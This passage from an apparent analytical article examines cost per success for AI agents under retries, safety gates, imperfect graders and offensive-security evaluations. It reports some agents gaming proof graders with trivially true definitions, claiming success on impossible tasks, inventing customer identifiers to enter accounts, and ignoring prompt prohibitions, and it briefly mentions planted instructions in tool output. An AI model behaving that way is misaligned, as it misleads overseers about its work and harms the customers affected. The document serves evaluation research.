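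Time per success equals the waiting time only if the runs happen one after another, as they did on Wang and Huang's server. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but can cost more. An attacker who started 175 runs of Irregular's first challenge at once would have a 95% chance of success in roughly the time of one run, but might pay about $667 for runs that were mostly unnecessary. Somebody who tries one run at a time can stop at the first success.

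### When the next attempt isn't like the last

The derivation assumes that runs are independent and have the same chance of success. Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, examined what happens when that chance differs between tasks. In his simplest case, half the tasks have a 90% chance of success and half have a 10% chance. One attempt at each task completes 50% of them, at a cost of 2*c* per success. Most of the remaining tasks are the hard ones, so allowing a second attempt after a failure raises completion only to 59% and raises the cost per success to about 2.5*c*.

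If every task had a 50% chance of success instead, the second attempt would raise the completion rate to 75% and the expected cost per success would stay at 2*c*. Further retries would keep raising the completion rate without changing the expected cost per success.

Huang then used recorded results from the coding agent OpenHands, which had made four attempts at each of 500 software tasks. He shuffled the order of the attempts and worked out what would have happened if the agent had stopped at its first success.

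| Attempts allowed | Tasks completed | Mean spend per task | Cost of each success added by the last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | $0.42 | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | $0.61 | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | $0.77 | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | $0.93 | $10.14 |

Four attempts completed 70.0% of the tasks, compared with the 97% or so expected if every attempt at every task had a 59.7% chance of success. The average cost per success rose from $0.70 after one attempt to $1.32 after four, and the successes added by the fourth attempt cost more than $10 each. The $0.70 figure is correct for one round of attempts, but it badly understates the cost of completing the remaining tasks. An operator deciding whether to allow another attempt should compare the value of a success with the cost in the last column.

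Huang's model resets the inputs after each failure, so the agent learns nothing from failed attempts. When an agent can see its earlier attempts, the chance of success may rise as it corrects mistakes or fall as it gets stuck. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) studies agents that write computer-checked mathematical proofs. It estimates the chance that the next attempt will succeed from the number of attempts so far and signs of progress in earlier failures. The estimate helps to decide whether another attempt is worth paying for.

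Repetition can also be useless. In one of Wang and Huang's runs, a small model sent 274 commands to list a directory. All of them failed, and 273 were identical. Separate runs can also fail together for the same sort of reason, such as a missing password or a misleading instruction. If a rule-based gate always refuses the only action that can complete a task, the chance of success is zero on every attempt.

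### Recognising a success

Stopping at the first success requires being able to recognise it. This is easy in Irregular's challenges, because the model either reaches a specific objective or doesn't. In other work, a person may have to check every result, including the wrong ones. If each check costs *v*, the expected cost per success becomes (*c* + *v*)/*p*. For the invented agent without a gate, a $2 check would raise this cost from $1.67 to $5.

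Erol and colleagues show that the measure can mislead badly when checking answers is free. They told a small model to answer multiple-choice science questions at random. By this measure, it cost about $0.0002 per question, compared with $8.07 for the best genuine model, because a guess costs almost nothing and is right about a quarter of the time. Nobody could use such a model without already having the answers. Erol and colleagues recommend excluding such guessers, requiring several correct answers in a row or adding a charge for each failure.

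### When a failure can end the attempt

Irregular argues that expected cost per success is a suitable measure for attackers who lose little when an attempt fails. They can target many systems at once, and a failed attempt often leaves the target unchanged. Attacks are hard to attribute, and defenders have to pick out real threats from many failed attempts and ordinary traffic. For such attackers, the main obstacle may be the cost of trying again.

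Expected cost per success is less suitable for an attack on one particular target where detection has serious consequences. A failed attempt can alert the defenders, who may strengthen the system or close that route for good. The chance of success within a few attempts may then matter more than cost.

A small extension of the formula shows how much can go wrong. Suppose that each failed attempt has a probability *q* of ending the attack for good. The chance of ever succeeding is then

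*p* ÷ (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

For Irregular's first challenge, with *q* set at an invented 5%, this comes to 26%. The average attacker makes about 15 attempts and spends $58. Dividing $58 by 0.26 gives $224, the same expected cost per success as when attackers can retry forever, although about three-quarters of them now never succeed. An attacker with thousands of similar targets can still use the $224 for planning, but it is almost useless for judging the prospects of an attacker with only one.

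Operators of ordinary agents can face the same problem. A customer whose booking goes wrong may not allow a second attempt, and the first may also have done harm. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, with 20 runs per task, and ranked them by cost per success, including the cost of failed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol came first at $0.127 and GPT-6 Astra came eighth. When the paper instead divided total cost by the number of tasks that a model completed in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol fell to third and GPT-6 Astra rose to second.

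## Which outcome to count as a success

Whether a safety intervention lowers the cost per success can depend on what counts as a success. In the invented example, the gate reduces passes from 60 to 54 but raises safe successes from 48 to 54.

| Invented example | No gate | Gate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per pass | $1.67 | $2.04 | +22% |
| Cost per safe success | $2.08 | $2.04 | −2% |
| Minutes per pass | 16.7 | 24.1 | +44% |
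| Minutes per safe success | 20.8 | 24.1 | +16% |

An intervention lowers the cost per success only if successes rise by a larger percentage than cost. Here, cost rises by 10% and safe successes by 12.5%, so each safe success gets slightly cheaper. Total time rises by 30%, so each safe success takes longer. A manager who counts safe successes will think the gate is worth its cost if the delay is acceptable, but one who counts passes will not.

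The 2% saving also depends on the agent finding a permitted route in six of the 20 blocked runs. If it found one in only four of them, at the same total cost, there would be 52 safe successes at $2.12 each, and the gate would be more expensive by either count.

*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) includes a real cost table of this kind. DeepSeek V4 Pro costs more than Nemotron 3 Ultra per run ($0.31 against $0.28) but less per solve ($0.53 against $0.60). It also costs more per "safe success" ($0.87 against $0.71).

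### What each denominator includes

A pass is the easiest outcome to count, since it needs only a test of the final result. Counting passes suits work where only that result matters. If the agent must also follow rules along the way, this measure penalises a gate for stopping forbidden shortcuts.

A verified pass is one confirmed with evidence from outside the agent. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* keeps three records of each run: what the model proposed, what the simulation tool executed, and a separate recalculation of the result. The recalculation can change a result substantially. One measure of electrical distortion was a few percent for a circuit model, but the full recording showed about 41%. The tool also has to enforce the important rules, because an agent read old answers even though its prompt prohibited this. The paper recommends publishing any cost per solved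 task with the success rate, the cost of failures, the token budget, the size of the base model and the treatment of invalid runs.

The number of safe successes depends on how strictly one reads the rules. In the *NOMOS* retail tests, passes without a violation rose from 187 to 218 with the gate. Much of that gain would disappear under a looser reading of the confirmation rule.

Compliance alone is a poor measure of success, because an agent that did nothing would score 100%. In the invented example, the gate raises compliance from 80% to that same score. *HarmonyGuard* (2025), which tests agents that use websites, reports the share of tasks that comply with the policy separately from the share that are both complete and compliant.

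Counting violations prevented has the same weakness. This outcome is a difference between two arms, so the matching cost is the extra cost of the intervention. The hypothetical gate prevents 20 violations for an extra $10, or 50 cents each. That figure can help a security team compare two gates that do equally little damage to useful work. But a gate that refused every action would also prevent all 20 violations, and it would probably save money because the agent would soon give up.

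Counting blocks can overstate the number of violations prevented. An agent that tries the same forbidden action five times may produce five blocks when there was only one violation to prevent. Sah and colleagues report the average number of rejections per run. They also mark a run as having an intervention if the environment returned an error for a badly formed tool call, which may have nothing to do with safety. Even in a careful count, a misdirected email counts as much as a deleted database unless someone puts a value on the harm.

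### Passed specifications and finished repositories

An evaluator can count each completed part of a long task as a success, or only the whole task. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice matters. It tests whether agents can build formally verified software, meaning software with mathematical proofs that it behaves as intended. Each proof concerns a specification, a precise statement of something the program must do. The agents write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that can check them mechanically.

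The benchmark has 43 repositories (software projects with several modules each) and 2,705 specifications, an average of 63 per repository. In code-and-proof mode, the agent writes both the program and the proofs. In proof-only mode, it receives a working program and writes only the proofs. Ye and colleagues tested four agents on every repository in both modes, for a total of 344 runs, each limited to 90 minutes. Two of the agents were GPT-5.5, one at medium and one at extra-high reasoning effort.

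| Agent | Mode | Total cost | Specifications passed | Cost per specification | Repositories finished | Cost per finished repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | Code and proof | $2,865 | 2,362 | $1.21 | 27 | $106 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | Code and proof | $928 | 1,759 | $0.53 | 2 | $464 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Code and proof | $1,983 | 1,610 | $1.23 | 8 | $248 |
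| Claude Sonnet 5 | Code and proof | $633 | 1,270 | $0.50 | 2 | $317 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | Proof only | $2,964 | 2,320 | $1.28 | 25 | $119 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | Proof only | $1,094 | 1,629 | $0.67 | 6 | $182 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Proof only | $2,279 | 1,970 | $1.16 | 10 | $228 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Proof only | $791 | 1,237 | $0.64 | 2 | $396 |

Sonnet 5 and medium-effort GPT-5.5 cost about half as much per specification as GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, but the extra-high setting is the cheapest per finished repository in both modes. Ye and colleagues put its advantage at a factor of two to four. In the table, the other agents cost 2.3 to 4.4 times as much per repository in the code-and-proof mode and 1.5 to 3.3 times as much in the proof-only mode.

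The two measures disagree because specifications vary greatly in difficulty. A cheap agent can pass the easy ones in every repository and still finish almost no repositories. In the code-and-proof mode, GPT-5.5 at medium effort passed 65% of all specifications but finished only two repositories. The extra-high setting cost 3.1 times as much and passed 87%, so the cost per passed specification more than doubled. But many of the additional passes were the last ones a repository needed, so the number of finished repositories rose to 27 and the cost per finished repository fell by about three quarters.

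The remaining specifications can also require a different kind of reasoning. In the piggybank repository, every agent passed the same 17 of 23 specifications in both modes and failed the same six. Each of the 17 concerns a single call to the program. Proving the other six requires an argument that covers every state the program could reach through any sequence of transactions. Counting specifications gives each agent a score of 74% on this repository, even though none of them could finish it.

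Ye and colleagues found that buying cheap specifications from several agents and combining them wouldn't have produced any more finished repositories. The three weaker agents finished 15 different repositories between them, and the strongest agent had finished all 15 in one mode or the other. Combining proofs is especially hard in the code-and-proof mode, because each agent proves things about the program it wrote itself.

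Ye and colleagues prefer to count finished repositories, because a program with an unproved specification may still contain the bug that the proof would have ruled out. That makes sense for a customer who needs the whole program verified. A customer who plans to finish the proofs by hand might reasonably pay for partial work, though the remaining specifications are likely to be the hardest.

The cost data are rough because in 223 of the 344 runs, the time limit stopped the agent before it reported its usage. Ye and colleagues estimated the cost of those runs by multiplying each run's length by the model's median cost per minute in the runs they could measure. These estimates make up 53% to 66% of each configuration's spending, so they draw conclusions only from the large gaps.

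Some of the large gaps also depend on very few successes. If GPT-5.5 at medium effort had finished three repositories instead of two in the code-and-proof mode, its cost per repository would have been $309 instead of $464, which is still almost three times the cost at the extra-high setting. The proof-only comparison between the two settings, $182 against $119, is much less reliable.

Partial and complete counts sometimes agree about which option is better. *FilingLoop* (2026) compares a fixed set of agents with an evolving set on reviewing and revising company disclosures. The evolving set cost $139.08 more over the whole stream of work, or $0.62 for each additional requirement fulfilled and $1.20 for each additional comment fully resolved. The stricter count nearly doubles the cost per success, but the evolving set did better on both counts.

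### Attackers and deployers

A fall in cost per success is good for a company that deploys an agent for legitimate work, but bad when the successes are attacks that a safeguard is supposed to prevent.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, published on 11 December 2025, reports cost per success for an attacker using GPT-5.2 Thinking. Irregular tested the model on three types of offensive security challenge and found average costs per success of $3.70, $10.80 and $12.90, assuming the same token prices as GPT-5. These averages leave out the challenges that the model never solved, which have no finite cost per success, so the full set looks cheaper to attack than it is.

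Irregular's later assessments compare models without giving dollar amounts. *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, published on the model's release day in 2026, reports that GPT-5.5 solved more multi-stage scenarios than GPT-5.4, at a lower cost per success. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cost per success was about the same as GPT-5.5's or slightly higher. According to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, successful runs with Astra cost substantially less than with GPT-5.6 Sol if both models have the same price per token.

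The Astra comparison covers only successful runs, so it doesn't measure cost per success. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, so Astra's cost per success was probably lower too, unless its failed runs were much more expensive. An attacker would pay the actual token price, which could be higher or lower than the assumed price.

Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI uses in deployment, so its figures indicate what an attack might cost if those safeguards failed. Measuring the safeguards' effect requires calculating the same ratio with them switched on, and that ratio is easy to misread.

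Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran models that could refuse, with three attempts at each of 39 offensive security challenges.

| Model | Attempts refused, out of 117 | Success rate | Cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 94.1% | $1.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% | $0.42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0% | none |

GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest cost per solve in the comparison, although it refused 91% of attempts. Refusals cost very little because they end the run almost immediately, and all 11 attempts that Sol didn't refuse succeeded. Fable 5 refused every attempt, so its cost per solve is undefined. Someone evaluating a safeguard would consider this the best possible result, while a deployer would consider it the worst.

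Whether Sol's $0.42 is worrying depends on the pattern of refusals. If the model refused at random, an attacker could keep asking and soon get through for less than a dollar. If it always refused the same challenges, asking again wouldn't help, and the $0.42 would describe only the few challenges it attempted. The ratio could be the same in both cases, so an evaluation of a safeguard also has to report how many tasks an attacker can complete at all and what happens after repeated requests. Kassianik and colleagues stopped each run at the first refusal they detected, so their results don't show how often the model would still refuse reworded requests.

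They also tested the deployer's side by asking about recorded security incidents that a defender might investigate. Sol refused none of 93 attempts and earned 91.4% of the available points, at $4.70 per 1,000 points. Fable 5 refused in five attempts and earned 88.4%, at $3.52 per 1,000. On these tests, the safeguards stopped most or all of the offensive work and hindered defenders little. However, the incident questions have been public for years, and some models could answer many of them without looking at the evidence, so the scores probably overstate the models' skill.

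A refusal can also stop legitimate offensive security work. Companies hire security testers to attack their systems, and a tester may make the same request as a criminal. The tester's success should count toward the deployer's ratio and the criminal's success toward the attacker's ratio, even if the two runs are otherwise identical.

### When the grader is wrong

An evaluator can count only the successes that a grader recognises. The grader may be a program, a language model or a person, and its mistakes affect the denominator of cost per success.

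A lenient grader makes weak safety interventions look cheaper than they are. Suppose a third arm of the invented example has a weak gate that catches only ten of the 20 forbidden attempts. The blocked and unblocked runs otherwise behave as before, so the total cost is $105, with 51 safe successes and six passes that break a rule. The table shows the results if the grader misses half of those six violations.

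| Invented example | Total cost | Actual safe successes | Actual cost of each | Safe successes counted | Apparent cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | $100 | 48 | $2.08 | 54 | $1.85 |
| Weak gate | $105 | 51 | $2.06 | 54 | $1.94 |
| Full gate | $110 | 54 | $2.04 | 54 | $2.04 |

All three arms appear to have 54 safe successes, and the ranking by cost is the reverse of the correct one. The grader's errors favor the arm with the most violations, because it has the most to overlook. In this example, having no gate looks cheaper than the full gate once the grader misses more than about 9% of violations. The problem could be worse if the same language model serves as both gate and grader, since it may miss the same violations in both roles.

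A safe success also combines two judgements that may come from different graders. On one of the two benchmarks in *HarmonyGuard*, a language model judges whether a run complied with the policy, and fixed rules determine whether it completed the task. On the other, fixed rules determine both. The formula is the same on both benchmarks, but the resulting figures could contain different errors.

Ye and colleagues' grader rejected 368 results in which the proof compiled but relied on an assumption or shortcut outside Lean's standard logic. Accepting them would hardly have changed the average cost per specification, since there were 14,157 passes across all the runs. The effect on a single repository could be much larger. In one, GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort properly proved 25 of 53 specifications and used a shortcut for the other 28, so a grader that checked only whether the proofs compiled would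 have counted the repository as finished.

Testing a program's output may not expose this sort of problem. During the benchmark's development, one agent defined a function so that its proofs were automatically true, and attached a real algorithm for the computer to run instead. The program's output matched the reference on 20,440 generated test cases. The grader now rejects submissions that use this technique.

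A grader can also apply its criteria correctly and still pass a flawed program, because the criteria leave out something important. Three of the four agents replaced an efficient algorithm for assigning jobs with one that tries every possible assignment. They satisfied all 19 specifications, none of which required the program to be fast. Ye and colleagues consider the replacement unusable in production, but the repository still counts as finished.

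Graders that are too strict have the opposite effect, and counting only whole tasks magnifies it. Before their final evaluation, Ye and colleagues found and repaired 38 defective specifications in nine of the repositories. Two specifications in one repository contradicted each other, so no program could satisfy both. An agent would have lost one specification out of 119 under partial credit, but if only finished repositories counted, no agent could have succeeded on that repository at any cost.

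People tend to notice more easily when a grader is too strict, because they look at failures. OpenAI manually examined GPT-5.2's failures on one image-safety test and found that the grader had wrongly marked acceptable answers as unsafe. To find bad runs that a lenient grader has passed, reviewers have to check a random sample of the passes. If they confirm 40 of 50 sampled passes, dividing the cost per pass by 0.8 gives an estimate of the cost per verified pass. For the invented agent without a gate, this raises the cost from $1.67 to $2.08. Each arm needs its own sample, because the share of passes that reviewers confirm may differ between arms.

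## What happens to a run's cost when a gate blocks

In the invented example, a blocked run costs $1.50, compared with $1.00 for the same run without the gate. But a block can also make a run cheaper. Its effect is the difference between what the run spends after the block and what it would have spent if the action had gone ahead:

extra cost of a blocked run = spending after the block − spending that would have followed the action

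The table below applies this to the agent from the section on run costs. The agent reads 20,000 tokens on its first turn and adds 2,000 per turn, and a 20-turn run costs $0.54 with caching. The gate blocks an action on turn 10. All the numbers are invented.

| What the agent does after the block | Turns | Cost | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | 10 | $0.26 | −51% |
| Revises the action once, then continues as planned | 21 | $0.57 | +6% |
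| Finds a permitted route that takes 12 more turns | 32 | $0.95 | +76% |
| Reports the problem and skips four turns of work that depended on the action | 17 | $0.45 | −16% |
| Continues with half as much new text per turn | 20 | $0.50 | −8% |

If the agent reported the problem and skipped nothing, the run would cost 6% more instead of 16% less. In the three cheaper rows, the agent does less work and may leave the task unfinished.

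### Stopping early

A refusal at the start of a run can save nearly all of its cost. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that operates a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Before the agent starts work, a gate inspects the computer and decides whether the task is possible. The gate tests feasibility rather than safety, but a safety gate that refused whole tasks at the start would affect cost in the same way.

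Of the 361 tasks, 27 were impossible. The gate blocked 20 of these and none of the possible ones. The paper's cost table covers all but one of the tasks.

| Task | Number | Mean cost | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible, and the gate refused it | 20 | $0.007 | 1 |
| Impossible, but the gate let it through | 7 | $0.369 | 31 |
| Possible | 333 | $0.131 | 20 |

The seven missed tasks cost 2.8 times as much as an ordinary task, and the agent claimed success at the end of every one. Kumar and colleagues say that the 20 refusals together cost less than one average task. But the rounded figures are $0.14 for the refusals and $0.131 for an ordinary task, so it's safer to call the two amounts about equal.

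If the refused tasks would otherwise have cost as much as the missed ones, the refusals saved about $7.24 on a total bill of roughly $46. But the gate also inspects the other 340 or so tasks, so the savings cover its cost only if those inspections cost less than about two cents each. A refusal costs less than one cent in total, which suggests that many inspections fall below that limit. Some probably don't, since in one task that Kumar and colleagues logged in detail, the gate made 20 of the 50 model calls. Part of that spending produces information the agent uses later, so it isn't purely a cost of checking.

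Stopping a run that was going to fail anyway can also save the cost of its remaining steps. In the same experiment, failed runs cost $0.312 on average and solved ones $0.085. Kumar and colleagues built a monitor that looks for signs of difficulty, such as repeated actions and unusually long reasoning. Stopping every run at the monitor's first alarm would have cut the total number of steps by 27%, but it would also have lowered the share of tasks solved from 80.3% to 72.3%, because some runs with an alarm went on to succeed.

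Stopping the runs would have reduced steps per solved task by 19%, an improvement by that measure, but the agent would have solved about 29 fewer tasks. An operator who values a finished task at much more than the price of a run would prefer to let the runs continue.

### Revising and retrying

Many gates let the agent try again after a block. Sah and colleagues measured what this adds to a run on τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark used to test *NOMOS*. They used 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, with another language model playing the customer. Two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, attempted every task three times in each of three arms, for a total of 2,970 runs.

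In the plain arm, the model acts directly. In the second arm, the same model plans each step, proposes an action and then checks it for general correctness. The third arm adds the company's policy to the checker's instructions. When the checker rejects an action, the model receives the reason and revises its proposal. The table compares the plain arm with the third arm.

| Model and tasks | Model calls per run | Tokens per run | Pass rate | Safe success rate |
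|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 11.6 → 25.0 (2.2×) | 32,500 → 90,100 (2.8×) | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 13.1 → 26.3 (2.0×) | 32,100 → 83,300 (2.6×) | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0% → 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 18.0 → 29.7 (1.7×) | 58,300 → 128,700 (2.2×) | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 18.4 → 29.7 (1.6×) | 52,900 → 107,700 (2.0×) | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

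Calls rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2 and tokens by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8. Pass rates hardly changed, apart from a drop of 3.4 percentage points for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, which is within the noise. Sah and colleagues call the added burden the "verifier tax".

Tokens rise faster than calls because the plans and the checker's comments lengthen the transcript that the model reads on each call. For GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks, the average call grew 29%, from about 2,800 tokens to 3,600. There were also 2.2 times as many calls, so total token use was 2.8 times as high. Sah and colleagues don't report dollar costs, and with caching the bill could rise by a different factor.

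Blocks account for only part of the increase. Planning and checking use model calls even when the checker approves everything. Putting the policy into the checker changed token use by between −6% and +4% compared with the general checker, so almost all of the extra token use came with the three-role design. The averages also combine runs with and without a rejection, so the cost of a block can't be calculated from them.

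Shorter runs may also hide some of the cost. At three calls per turn, 25.0 calls cover at most about eight turns, while GPT-OSS-20B averaged 11.6 turns on airline tasks in the plain arm, so the runs with a checker probably ended sooner.

With the policy checker, half of GLM-4-9B's airline runs used fewer than 83,000 tokens, but one in 20 used about 335,000 or more. Sah and colleagues attribute these long runs to repeated loops of rejection and revision, but the loops probably explain only some of them. One in 20 runs in the plain arm also used at least 129,000 tokens, three times that arm's median, and only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a checker had three rejections in a row.

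Repeated attempts achieved little in those 28 runs. The checker gave the same reason for all three rejections in each run, and only one run completed its task. Over 95% of rejections weren't followed by another rejection in the same turn, so a higher retry limit would have made almost no difference.

Runs with a rejection did somewhat worse overall. Among the runs with a checker, 21.3% of those with no rejection and no software error completed their task, compared with 18.7% of those with rejections only and 7.7% of those with both rejections and software errors. Some of this gap may be because harder tasks lead to more rejections.

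A more specific cause of the low rates of safe success is that agents used made-up or unsupported data. Sah and colleagues report that the checker intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's forbidden proposals on retail tasks, yet 93.7% of that model's retail runs contained such data, usually a customer or order identifier. In one run without a checker, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" at postcode 12345 and got into an account. The checker was badly placed to catch this kind of violation because its instructions required it to approve searches for a customer's identity.

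With the checker, GLM-4-9B's cost per safe success fell from about 8.7 million tokens to 2.8 million on airline tasks, but rose from about 2.0 million to 3.7 million on retail tasks. The number of safe successes rose from one to seven on airline tasks and from nine to ten on retail tasks. These counts of safe successes are too small to show whether the checker is worth the tokens it uses.

Dantas and colleagues warn that the verifier-tax finding needs independent replication because it rests on a single study, whose risk of bias they rate as moderate. They also cite four later studies as corroboration, but these came from a search outside their systematic review. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models may recover differently. The rule-based gate in *NOMOS* increased the number of retail passes without a violation, so a gate that refuses actions doesn't always leave the agent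 stuck.

### Finding another way to finish

Helping an agent finish its task safely after a block costs more than stopping it. *S^3* (Xiao, Wang and Sun, 2026) compared the two approaches with an agent that does simulated household jobs. Each task combined a harmless action with a dangerous one, such as putting a book on a table and then pouring water over a television. A separate guard model checked the agent's work at several stages, including its plans, its choice of tools and the results those tools returned.

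The guard only blocked the dangers it detected in one arm, while in the other it also removed the cause so that the agent could continue with the harmless part. For example, if a tool's output contained a planted instruction, the guard deleted the instruction and passed on the rest. The table shows the results for the six types of risk.

| Source of the danger | Guard calls per task: block only | Guard calls per task: with recovery | Safe completions: block only | Safe completions: with recovery |
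|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 1.0 | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| Agent's stored memory | 2.0 | 15.7 | 0% | 100% |
| Corrupted plan | 3.1 | 12.1 | 14.8% | 100% |
| Wrong choice of tool | 7.3 | 11.9 | 0% | 97.8% |
| Accident while acting | 8.8 | 13.3 | 0% | 100% |
| Text returned by a tool | 4.3 | 10.0 | 8.9% | 100% |

In all six cases, blocking alone used fewer guard calls than blocking and helping the agent recover, but it almost never produced a safe completion. For corrupted plans, blocking alone used about 21 guard calls per safe completion, compared with 12 with recovery help. For dangerous text in a tool's output, it used 48, compared with 10. In the other four cases, blocking alone produced no safe completions, so its number of guard calls per safe completion is undefined.

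Part of the difference in guard calls is due to continuing runs needing more checks. Xiao and colleagues don't report time or money, and their count excludes the household agent's own model calls. They also built the benchmark themselves and acknowledge that some of the safety rules closely fit its risks. Recovery may work less well against dangers nobody anticipated.

The guard's message to the agent after a block can greatly affect how often the guard has to intervene. Xiao and colleagues tested a version that removed the danger but didn't advise the agent against retrying. With corrupted plans, the guard had to intervene 7.8 times per task instead of once, and its calls rose from 12.1 to 40.9. The guidance made much less difference for the other five risks. An operator could test this cheaply by changing the refusal message and counting how often the agent repeats a blocked action.

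### Reporting the problem

A report can take a single turn, but the cost depends on what the agent does next and who has to deal with the report. In one of Sah and colleagues' airline runs, a customer claimed to have bought a ticket ten hours earlier and asked for a full refund. The airline's record showed the booking was more than 24 hours old, and the fare didn't allow a refund. The agent started to process the refund anyway, and the checker rejected it.

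The agent then explained the policy, the customer objected twice, and the agent transferred the case to a human. The benchmark counted the run as a success. In a real company, an employee would still have to speak to the customer, possibly for longer than the agent did. The report could also save money if it prevented an improper refund, which might cost far more than the run.

### Substituting a permitted action

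A gate can choose a replacement action, so a block doesn't require another model call. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tests such a gate on a simulated distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture into purer products. A language model proposes purity targets every five minutes. Before the plant acts on a proposal, the gate simulates the next 30 minutes and checks the result against nine safety limits. If the result breaks a limit, the gate uses the last targets it accepted instead.

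Over 200 runs, the gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals. In 318 cases, it replaced the proposal with different targets. In another 221, the proposal and its replacement were identical, so the block changed nothing. The remaining 51 blocks ended the run because the gate hadn't yet accepted any targets to use as a replacement.

The plant's normal purity target lay exactly on a safety limit, so even a tiny overshoot in the simulation counted as a violation. This caused 534 of the 590 blocks. Multiplying 590 by an assumed cost or benefit per block would therefore give a misleading total. Changing the target or the limit slightly might remove many of the blocks without making the plant less safe, though an engineer would have to confirm that.

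The early endings also make the gate look cheaper than it is. If every run had lasted the full hour, the model would have made 2,400 proposals, so ending 51 runs at the first proposal avoided 23% of them. But those 51 runs, about a quarter of the total, provided no control of the plant. In some of the other runs, the gate blocked 11 of the 12 proposals, so an operator would have paid for 11 model calls without using the results. Rosenthal simulated only one column, so other plants may produce a very different mix of blocks.

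### Carrying on with less information

Sometimes an agent finishes its task without the information that a block kept from it. Finder, Elovic and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AX is the New AEO* on real websites, some of which block automated visitors. Website owners impose these blocks, whereas a safety gate belongs to the agent's operator, but the agent is refused in both cases. Four agents answered buyers' questions about the prices, features and set-up of 1,056 businesses' products, in 37,927 runs.

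All four authors work at ora, a company that ranks websites by how easily agents can use them. They used ora's ranking to divide the businesses into two equal groups. They conclude that businesses should make their websites easier for agents to read, and the company has an interest in that conclusion. The paper discloses that the ranking is the authors' own and doesn't present it as independent.

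| | Easy-to-read websites | Hard-to-read websites | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per run | 5.5 | 6.8 | +23% |
| Time per run | 47.8 seconds | 55.0 seconds | +15% |
| Cost per run | $0.068 | $0.079 | +16% |
| Answers based on the business's own website | 78% | 56% | −29% |

The websites in the hard-to-read group blocked agents 2.1 times as often, but the groups also differed in other ways. Some websites load their text with scripts that many agents don't run. Finder and colleagues matched the groups on fame and other characteristics but not on how much information the websites published. Blocks alone therefore don't account for the increases in the table.

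Finder and colleagues count an answer as grounded if the agent read the business's website and used no outside source. Averaged over the four agents, cost per grounded answer was 64% higher for the hard-to-read group. Cost per run was only 16% higher, so most of the difference came from fewer grounded answers.

Answers not built from the business's website were less useful on average, but counting them as worthless is too harsh. In a smaller test of accuracy, they gave 34.3% of the requested facts correctly, compared with 48.3% for answers built from the website.

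The agent answered anyway in about 99% of the runs where it hit a dead end on a website. In one run, the website of the software company HashiCorp blocked the agent twice. The agent then searched the web seven times and ended up on two competitors' blogs. A buyer who saw only the final answer might not realise that the agent had failed to read HashiCorp's own pages.

For three of the four agents, runs on hard-to-read websites cost 6 to 36% more because the agents searched and read more. The fourth agent, eve, read 16% less text, and its runs cost 7% less. But fewer of its answers were grounded, so its cost per grounded answer still rose 11%.

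## Why average cost can stay flat while blocked runs get dearer

In the invented example, the gate makes a blocked run 50% more expensive, but the average run costs only 10% more because four out of five runs are never blocked.

A gate raises average cost by the cost of inspection plus the block rate times the extra cost of a blocked run (see the section on run costs). The block rate is therefore the weight on that extra cost in the average. If the gate blocked only 2% of runs, the same 50% increase would raise the average by 1%.

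A percentage change in the cost of blocked runs affects the average in proportion to those runs' share of spending, which can differ from their share of runs. Suppose the gate blocks 20 of 100 runs, and that without the gate those 20 would cost $2 each and the other 80 would cost $1 each. The 20 runs would then account for a third of spending, so a 50% increase in their cost would raise the average by about 17%.

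The average can also stay flat because higher costs on some blocked runs cancel out savings on others. If the gate added $0.50 to ten of the blocked runs and ended the other ten early, saving $0.50 on each, average cost wouldn't change. The median is even less informative, because most runs are never blocked. In the original example, the median is $1.00 in both arms, while the 95th percentile rises from $1.00 to $1.50.

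Cost per pass is diluted in the same way:

| Invented example | No gate | Gate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per run, all 100 runs | $1.00 | $1.10 | +10% |
| Cost per run, the 20 affected runs | $1.00 | $1.50 | +50% |
| Cost per pass, all 100 runs | $1.67 | $2.04 | +22% |
| Cost per pass, the 20 affected runs | $1.67 | $5.00 | +200% |
| Minutes per pass, all 100 runs | 16.7 | 24.1 | +44% |
| Minutes per pass, the 20 affected runs | 16.7 | 83.3 | +400% |

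With the gate, each pass among the affected runs costs three times as much and takes five times as long. But all 12 of their passes without the gate broke a rule. If only safe successes count, these runs produced six successes for $30 with the gate and none without it.

### How many runs it takes to see the difference

Dilution also makes the extra cost hard to detect. The usual formula for comparing two averages gives the number of runs each arm needs:

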